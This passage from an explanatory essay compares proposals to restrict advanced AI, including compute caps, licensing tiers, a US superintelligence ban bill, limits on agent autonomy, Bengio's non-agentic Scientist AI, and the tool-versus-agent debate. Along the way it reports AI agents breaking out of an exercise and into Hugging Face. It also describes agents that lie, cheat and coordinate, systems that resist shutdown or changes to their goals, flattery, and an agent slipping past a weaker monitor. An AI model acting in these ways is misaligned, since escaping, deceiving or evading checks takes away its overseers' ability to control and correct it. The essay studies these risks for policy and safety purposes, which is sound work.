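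It isn't clear where the pharmacy's prescription assistant would fit. Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow AI covers systems designed and trained for a limited set of tasks, but the model inside the assistant can do far more than handle prescriptions. The pharmacy could try to qualify by arguing that the assistant is passive, provided a pharmacist approves every order.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A developer with $50 billion in assets has no more to lose from an accident that does $2.5 trillion of damage than from one that does $50 billion, and no one could collect damages if humanity lost control of civilisation. Aguirre therefore adds limits that don't depend on a company's incentives.

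### Limits on computation

Researchers measure the computation behind an AI system in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure training by the total FLOP it takes, and running the model afterwards by the FLOP it takes per second.

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need about 20 billion years to reach that number. The essay estimates that developers had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so in March 2025 the cap would still have allowed training runs at least ten times as large.

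The cap for running a system would be 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed this allows depends heavily on how the system works. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed, so a system at the cap could process text at least 10,000 times faster than a person. Reasoning takes much more computation, because the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and that a competent person takes 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. Matching that person's speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the entire cap.

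The training cap is meant to limit how powerful a system becomes, and the running cap is meant to limit how quickly it can operate. Aguirre prefers computation to more direct measures because officials could count it. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and they could build in security features like those in phones so that the hardware enforced the limits.

But computation is only a stand-in for the properties Aguirre worries about, and he acknowledges that better data and algorithms can reduce how much of it a system needs. In his essay's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to write at the speed of human thought, while a version of Meta's Llama that performed about as well needed as little as a tenth of that. Each improvement lets a more capable system fit under the same cap, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps or accept that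 they mainly delay such systems.

### Would the scheme prohibit AGI?

*Keep the Future Human* describes the decision as a choice not to build humanity's replacement, but its table of tiers is more permissive. A company could build and sell a system that was strong in autonomy, generality and capability if it met the requirements of RT-3. The table outright prohibits only systems above the caps on computation.

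Part of the mismatch comes from the definitions. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, and stresses that no single person could meet this standard. A system qualifies for RT-3 by matching experts across a broad range of tasks, which is much easier. RT-3 therefore includes systems well short of full AGI, and licensing some of those doesn't contradict a ban on full AGI. However, the table has no tier for full AGI, so one built with less computation than the caps allow would also be in RT-3.

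The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, removes most of the remaining conflict by making the prohibition conditional. It says that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure". Since Aguirre also believes that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably care about what people want, no developer could honestly meet that condition today. RT-3 would work as a ban for as long as regulators took the word "guarantee" literally. But regulators of aircraft and medicines ask only for strong evidence that serious harm is rare, and if an AI authority did the same, RT-3 would become an ordinary licence.

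RT-3 also leaves a gap between training and deployment. It requires an approved plan before training but the guarantee only before deployment, so a developer could have a finished system in its laboratory while still collecting the evidence for the guarantee. OpenAI's agents broke out during an exercise, before anyone had considered whether it was fit for customers. For dangers that arise before deployment, the plan matters at least as much as the guarantee, but the table sets weaker requirements for the plan.

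### When human approval stops helping

*Control Inversion*, a later essay by Aguirre, concentrates on superintelligence. According to Keep the Future Human, the essay's thesis is that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Aguirre had already made that claim in the first essay, but *Control Inversion* explains in more detail what control would require. People would have to be able to understand what the system was doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

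The essay gives three reasons to expect that people couldn't control such systems. A system that pursues goals has reason to resist people who want to change those goals, and it would be faster and smarter than they are. Even a perfectly well-meaning system would think too quickly, and in too much depth, for anyone to supervise it meaningfully. And companies in a race have good commercial reasons to hand more and more decisions over to these systems.

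Speed is the most important addition. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's baseline for superintelligence is a large number of systems, each much more capable than the best human expert and running at 100 times human speed. If their overseers took a week to consider a decision, the systems would do almost two years' worth of thinking in that time. Overseers who insisted on approving everything would have to approve most decisions without careful review or give up the benefits they built the systems to provide.

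Leaving out autonomy may not make a general and capable system manageable, because human approval protects people only if they can judge what they are approving. Aguirre comes close to making this point in the first essay's discussion of superhuman "advice", a word he considers disingenuous if the adviser is far more powerful than the person advised. Somebody who can't follow the reasoning behind a recommendation can't rule out that the system would have made an equally convincing case for the opposite. Worrying about the combination of all three properties therefore makes sense at moderate levels of capability, but at extreme levels, generality and capability may be dangerous enough without autonomy. That is a reason to directly prohibit systems above a certain level of capability.

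### Prohibiting superintelligence by name

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description covers generality and capability but not autonomy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the statement, and a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its wording.

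The Statement is stricter than Aguirre's tiers in requiring public support. Under the tiers, a company with a flawless safety case could deploy an RT-3 system, but the Statement would prohibit even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe if most people didn't want it. The Statement is more lenient in another respect, because it doesn't restrict systems below superintelligence, even highly autonomous agents that match human experts.

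It is hard to know in advance whether a training run would break a ban on a level of capability. Aguirre notes that larger models almost certainly have new abilities, but that it is hard to predict which ones. A developer may therefore learn that a run will produce a superintelligence only once it has done so, when the ban has already failed. The Statement does not explain how anyone would recognise a system that was approaching superintelligence. This omission is reasonable in a public appeal and makes it easier for people with different worries to sign, but a legislator would have to supply the missing criteria.

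*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, tries to deal with this. It would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and prohibit several things that might lead to it, including AI that improves other AI and systems able to break out of the environment in which people run them. It would also prohibit "unbounded" systems, meaning those whose developers can't reliably establish in advance what the system will and won't be able to do. This last prohibition is close to Gebru and Torres's view, because it rules out a system for having unknown abilities, whether or not it has done anything alarming.

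### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026, bills in both the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI. The main American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

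According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's first definition combines generality with capability, so a machine that only answered questions would be illegal if it did so better than people on most subjects. Sanders's own explanation is closer to Aguirre's. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports an interview in which he asked whether people want a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control". The bill's second definition fits this fear better, because planning and carrying out a takeover requires agency as well as capability.

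The bill also uses "superintelligence" for less advanced systems than most people in the field do. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went furthest. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Aguirre uses the term "human-competitive" for general AI that performs tasks at an average human level, and in March 2025 he counted Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 as examples. On a literal reading, the summary would have banned both as superintelligent. The introduced bill, as Stan describes it, has a stricter definition, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains. But that definition still depends heavily on which humans the system has to beat, and Aguirre objects to the whole idea of a "human level" because people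 differ so much in what they can do.

Along with the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, and GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, exceeds the threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, as Stan reported, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

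The bill deals with the problem of timing through what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason's article describes two, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more. The sixth may be an ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' first announcement gave as an example of a dangerous ability. In the terms used so far, they sort roughly as follows:

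| Precursor trait | Autonomy, generality, capability or something else? |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it | Capability in one field; full automation also needs autonomy |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Capability in one field, and autonomy if nobody told the system to do it |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability in one field |
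| Deceiving humans | Something else: a kind of behaviour, which takes some capability |
| Modifying its own functions | Mostly autonomy, since the system changes what people built |
| Subverting shutdown commands (if this is the sixth) | Autonomy, in the form of resistance to human control |

The bill's first definition of superintelligence depends on breadth, but a narrow system could have any of these traits. For example, a specialised biology model that answers only questions about proteins might help someone to design a weapon. In Aguirre's scheme, the model would be in RT-1 or RT-2 and could be sold with the right evidence. Under the bill, that single trait is enough to make it illegal. Much depends on the exact wording of the traits, since a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, though a court would be unlikely to jail its programmer.

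### Would the bill ban AI that already exists?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. The argument relies on the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both are precursor traits, so the bill would ban these models if the press release is accurate.

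People could still argue about how much acceleration counts as "great". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. But Reason points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without qualifying that word. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill would punish companies for what their systems could do, whether or not they have done any harm.

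The last complaint isn't very strong, because much safety law applies before any harm occurs. Governments close unlicensed reactors without waiting for a leak. The complaint about existing systems is harder to dismiss. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence because it is still hypothetical might not expect the same law to prohibit a product they use at work.

At the bill's launch, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring, Roll Call reported. His remarks came two months before the Reason article and concern the pause, so they don't answer the point about precursor traits. A better reply could start from the first summary, in which the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". This suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed the prohibited ability, but developers may not be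 able to do that reliably without damaging the rest of the model.

The sponsors may also not see the objection as a problem. In their announcement, Casar said that AI companies had gone in four years from the first version of ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. On that view, a law that left current models alone would not achieve its purpose. Some people who share the worry think this goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority, although several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it.

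In a later interview, released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would drop the test of general superiority over humans and cover a single activity. It would also need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which Casar doesn't yet have. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and never defines it.

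## Why do some researchers object to autonomy or agency by itself?

Gebru and Torres object to generality, and Aguirre to the combination of generality, autonomy and capability, but not everyone in their camps agrees. Margaret Mitchell, an AI-ethics researcher, and three colleagues object to autonomy, and would accept quite general systems as long as people kept some control over them. Yoshua Bengio, whose main worry is loss of control, objects to agency. He wants to build a system that could answer almost any question better than a human expert but would have no goals of its own.

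### Who controls the program?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people run more risk the more control they hand over to an AI agent. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into about a year and a half later. Their scale has five levels, which depend on how much the AI model decides about the running of the program around it. For the pharmacy's prescription assistant, the levels might look like this:

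| Level | What the model controls | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Draft a reply for the pharmacist to read |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sort requests into "repeat" and "ask the doctor" |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function, including the choice of tool | Choose the stock database and look up a drug |
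| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, in what order, and when to stop | Check the patient's record, order the drug and text the patient |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it can write and run new code | Write a program to order from a supplier that nobody connected it to |

A chatbot that only answers questions is at the bottom of this scale, no matter how many subjects it covers or how well it answers. Mitchell and colleagues treat versatility as a separate feature, so even a fairly narrow system can reach the top level.

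They want developers to stop short of the top level of autonomy, but they define that level in two ways. In their table, a system is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. In their introduction, it must also be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". The difference matters because coding agents now write and run programs all day, usually within limits that somebody has set. An agent that writes a short script to add up a column of figures is fully autonomous under the table's definition, but not under the introduction's if the script can't reach anything else.

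The scale also measures control over the program, not the size of the consequences. A multi-step agent with a ready-made function for bank transfers could empty an account without writing any code.

### Fourteen values

To find out what people gain and lose as autonomy increases, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They identified 14 values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage, and asked how autonomy affects each one.

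They conclude that more autonomy means more risk in the areas of flexibility, privacy, safety and security. An agent that can pay for things from a bank account can also drain it, and one with access to phone calls and social media could publish intimate details. Actions that seem safe one at a time may do harm in combination. They compare this danger to the "paperclip maximiser" from AI safety, an imaginary machine that pursues a trivial goal with disastrous results. The security risk changes most at the highest level of autonomy. Below that level, developers decide which code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. At the highest level, the agent writes its own code and could create a breach that no developer had foreseen.

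Problems with accuracy, consistency, truthfulness, trust and humanlikeness start in the underlying model, and autonomy adds to them. A mistake that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can make an agent choose the wrong tool, and later steps then build on the error. An agent could also tailor false stories to people's fears and post them on several platforms. People are especially likely to misplace their trust in a system that is right most of the time. Humanlikeness fits this group poorly, because people can become attached to a simple chatbot and the paper gives no reason why autonomy would make that worse.

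The other five values are assistiveness, efficiency, relevance, equity and sustainability, and autonomy can help or harm each of them. An agent might guide a blind person up a busy staircase, but it might also replace a worker. It saves its owner time unless tracing its errors takes just as long. Personalised results can be more useful, but they can also reinforce a user's prejudices. A meeting assistant could show who is talking too much, though its model may have learned from biased data. Agents might forecast wildfires, but running their models produces carbon emissions and uses drinking water.

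These are reasoned judgements, since Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how much harm systems cause at each level. Their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" goes too far. By their own account, assistiveness increases at every level, and greater autonomy might solve environmental problems in ways people wouldn't have thought of. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that moving to full autonomy adds more risk than benefit.

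### The case for semi-autonomous systems

Mitchell and colleagues think that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance. The size of the advantage depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and what the people involved do. They call for reliable ways to override agents, clear limits on what agents may do, and new methods of checking that agents stay within those limits.

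Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The example supports keeping people in control, but the people in 1980 had a second source of information. Someone who approves an agent's next step may have only the agent's own account of the situation.

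The main objection to banning full autonomy comes from supporters of AGI, who expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains. Some hold that AGI would be fully autonomous by nature, in which case a ban would also give up those benefits. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. Their position differs greatly from that of Gebru and Torres, who reject AGI as a goal. Mitchell and colleagues also don't address the cost of control, since companies that want AGI to replace workers would still need people to supervise it.

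### Systems that set their own objectives

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite Mitchell's paper and agree with its conclusion, but they define full autonomy differently. They use a three-level scale from a 1990 work on intelligent control. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, at level 2 it also adapts to changes around it, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

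The two definitions can rank systems in opposite orders. An agent that writes and runs unrestricted code to finish an assigned job is fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition, but only level 2 by Adewumi's if it keeps to that job. A system that invented its own objectives but could use only a fixed set of tools would be at the top of Adewumi's scale and one level below the top of Mitchell's. Adewumi and colleagues might still accept such a system with proper oversight.

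Adewumi and colleagues care more about oversight than about the level of autonomy. They consider a lethal autonomous weapon at level 2 an existential threat if no responsible person oversees it, even though it never chooses its own objectives. Some writers reply that fully autonomous weapons could be morally justified if they reliably obeyed the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues answer that this leaves open whose laws the weapons would follow and how anyone would confirm that they were reliable.

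They also reject a time limit after which AI could become fully autonomous, because some of their arguments don't depend on the state of the technology. Their list of 12 arguments begins with the threat to human existence and includes the prejudice over race, gender and class that systems learn from their training data. The list combines the main worry of the safety proposals with one that is common in AI ethics.

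Aguirre may also refer directly to Mitchell. In a footnote on autonomous systems, Aguirre recommends an unnamed review of what "autonomous agent" means, "along with ethical arguments against building them". Mitchell's paper fits that description and came out a month before Aguirre's essay, so it is probably the review in question, though the footnote's wording doesn't confirm this.

### Why Bengio objects to goals

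Human approval is central to Mitchell's case, but it may not be enough if the system has a reason to influence the person who approves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that current training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of examples of deception and self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, which can encourage flattery as well as honesty. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain more control over its surroundings, since both make success more likely. Even a system that can only talk could pursue its goals by influencing the people who read its answers.

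Incidents in 2026 such as the break-in at Hugging Face made unintended goals look more plausible. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents even coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

The 2025 paper divides agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Aguirre's argument about the triple intersection is similar, but it includes generality instead of goal-directedness.

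Bengio therefore doesn't object to agency in every machine. The paper says that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe enough because they know little outside their own field, although several could still collude. It proposes that general, highly capable systems have no goals.

### How a Scientist AI would work

Bengio's proposed system is called Scientist AI because it would try to understand the world without trying to change it. It has two main parts, a world model that produces theories and an "inference machine" that uses them to answer questions. In outline, it would work like this:

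1. Software prepares the training data so that a claim becomes a record of who made it. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" becomes the fact that somebody wrote those words, and the system has to work out separately how likely they are to be true.
2. The world model proposes theories about what caused the data. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and if it is short. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.
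3. The inference machine, a neural network, receives a question and a possible answer. It estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories, with more weight on the better ones.
4. Before anyone sees the result, the system estimates whether releasing it could cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

The average in the third step can be written as

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

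where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a chemist asks whether a mixture will explode when heated, and two theories explain the existing data equally well. If one puts the probability at 80% and the other at 2%, the Scientist AI should answer 41%. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, so a conventional system might confidently answer 2%.

The two parts are separate because describing how the world works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. That network can learn from any number of practice games generated from the rules. In the same way, the inference machine could learn from examples generated by the world model. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to produce, so the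 methods had not yet been shown to work at the scale of leading AI models.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives two examples of what a user would see. If a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the output might be 0.05, meaning a 5% chance. If the statement is that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, the system might internally estimate a 55% chance that the steps work. It compares the risk of harm from releasing that figure with the risk from withholding it. If releasing it has a 30% chance of causing harm, the system returns only the word "noprediction".

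The same check could monitor other companies' agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit that people have chosen. Bengio and colleagues say the Scientist AI must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find a way around it.

### What LawZero has shown so far

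LawZero's main result is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on "consequence-invariance", the rule that training may never reward the system for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. Training that rewarded a system for how its released predictions turned out could likewise encourage it to make them come true. The Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, which its answers can't change.

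The central theorem puts an upper bound of C × R on the probability of training a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

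The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It assumes that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The paper states what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but doesn't supply a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

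LawZero has not yet presented a working Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. The research papers on LawZero's website include experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The experiments found that these models can detect when somebody has disturbed their internal activity. This is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design.

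LawZero's first product will probably be less ambitious than the full design. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The 2025 paper's short-term plan was to make such a guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. That would be quicker than starting from scratch, but according to the paper, it would probably provide weaker safety assurances because the existing model has already learned by imitation and reward.

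### Is there a line between predicting and acting?

The main objection to the Scientist AI is that Bengio draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas an ordinary classifier, which sorts things into categories, has none. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. If a person then plays whichever move gets the best grade, the classifier has become a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

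Another participant answered that the important difference is how training selects a system's outputs. At one extreme, a system takes many actions a second and learns from a company's share price over several years, so its training rewards it for pushing the world in a particular direction. At the other extreme, a system learns only from whether each answer was accurate. If people decide to use an answer differently, an agent may have to change the answer to reach its goal, while an oracle, a system that only answers questions, should give the same answer either way.

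The critic agreed that agency is a matter of degree and that Bengio's measures would reduce it, but expected them to fail in systems with superhuman abilities. The reply gives the distinction a clear meaning, but only for the model by itself. The chess classifier grades a move the same way whoever is going to play it, but combining it with a program that always plays the highest-graded move creates an agent. As *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out, people have to enforce the commitment to keep such a program away from the predictor.

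### A chatbot or an oracle

Mitchell's position allows a general chatbot, since a person decides what to do with every answer. Bengio would still worry about the chatbot, because its training may have given it goals that it could pursue through its users. His position does allow a superhuman oracle, which Mitchell's scale would also put near the bottom. The oracle would be a router on that scale, because its safety check uses the model's estimate to determine whether the program releases an answer.

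Bengio and colleagues disagree more clearly with Mitchell and colleagues about agents. Bengio and colleagues see a Scientist AI guardrail as a practical way to reduce the danger if society builds general agents anyway. Mitchell and colleagues would still object if the agent could write and run unrestricted code, because software would be checking software and no person would be in control. They would also reject a narrow laboratory robot with the same freedom to program itself. Bengio might accept that robot if it knew only about drug discovery and could operate only its own equipment.

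Gebru and Torres's objection would still apply to the oracle, since people could ask it about anything. Its task is more definite than a chatbot's, though, because in principle each properly posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights. Testers couldn't calculate that probability, but they could check whether events the system rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time. They couldn't do this for questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

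## Can a general and capable system be kept from acting on its own?

Bengio, Mitchell and Aguirre all allow for a general system that only answers questions, so they assume that a system can be good at almost everything and still leave action to people. If they are wrong, a rule against combining autonomy, generality and capability would in practice ban capable general models, which is close to what Gebru and Torres want. People debated this assumption for years before anyone had built such a system, so there are old predictions to check.

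### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that an AI could be general and capable without acting on its own. He was critiquing the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the critique, quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. In the post's example, an AI looks for ways to prevent human suffering and finds two, killing everyone and curing every disease. An agent might start killing people, but anyone who read that plan in a tool's report would reject it.

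Karnofsky's example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to the user. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that AGI agents would be dangerous but thought that nobody needed to build them. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes his prediction that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Changing an agent into a tool seemed easy to him. For example, IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky found this reassuring, but changing a tool into an agent may also be easy.

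In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that having a person decide whether to act on a system's advice would provide much protection. He pointed out that if someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check it. Rewarding the tool for accurate predictions could make things worse. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

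Two of Yudkowsky's other points bear more directly on whether a tool would stay a tool. First, most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because human advice would take too long or add too little. Second, he expected tools and agents to be much more similar in their internal workings than in their outward behavior, since both need a model of the world and a way to plan. If so, they differ only in a small final step, where the plan is either displayed on a screen or sent to something that executes it.

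Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) turned these doubts into a prediction about competition. Branwen expected tools to be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents, for two reasons. First, a company whose system waits for a person to act will lose business to one whose system acts on its own. Second, acting helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to look at next, run an experiment, consult a database or spend longer on a hard problem, while a tool is limited to what people give it. On this view, letting a system act improves its answers, so even a developer who wanted only good answers would have a reason to build an agent.

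Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered the most detailed alternative in *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that AI could become able to do almost any task without anyone building a single general agent. The ability would come from many services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and limited time, including services that develop new services. Together they would be general, but none of them would pursue a general goal. A hospital might use one service to read scans and another to draft letters. If it needed translations from Tigrinya, a development service could build a translator.

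Aguirre favours composite systems in which people can follow how the parts work together and no part is close to AGI, and he cites Drexler's model as a forerunner. He concedes that such systems may take more engineering than one large network. His proposed limits on computation are attractive partly because they would make the large network harder to build and composite systems more practical by comparison.

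Without such limits, companies instead built large models that do many kinds of work, and many services that seem separate, like the pharmacy's prescription assistant, run on one of these models. Karnofsky's view held up better for a while. The first popular chatbots were general but hardly acted at all, which would have surprised anyone who thought that so much ability required an agent.

### How a text generator becomes an agent

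A language model only produces text. To make it act, a programmer writes a fairly short program around it, called a scaffold, which works roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, with instructions for requesting each one.
2. The model writes some text. If the text contains a request, such as to open a file or search the web, the scaffold carries it out.
3. The scaffold adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
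4. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished, or reaches a limit on time or cost.

The scaffold can also save notes to a file and return them later, giving the model a memory beyond the text it can take in at once. In Karnofsky's terms, the scaffold replaces explaining an action to a person with carrying it out. The model does the same thing as before. A basic scaffold takes perhaps a hundred lines of code.

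Early agents of this kind repeated themselves or lost track of the goal, and one wrong step could ruin the rest of the task. Developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to this method. When the practice tasks involve tools, a model learns to use them and to recover from its mistakes.

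In 2026, OpenAI marketed its leading general model largely on its ability to act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

Branwen was clearly right about the economic pressure. The evidence that models must act to learn is more mixed. Reinforcement learning also made models better at mathematics, which they can practise by reasoning at length without acting on anything outside their own text. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a system that thinks for a long time and never uses a tool. But a model that has learned to work through a long problem has also learned much of what it would need to act as an agent.

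### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures progress on long tasks with what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes an average of the successful times. It then connects a model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has the form

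P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. If β were 1, the agent would finish a task twice as long as its horizon one time in three.

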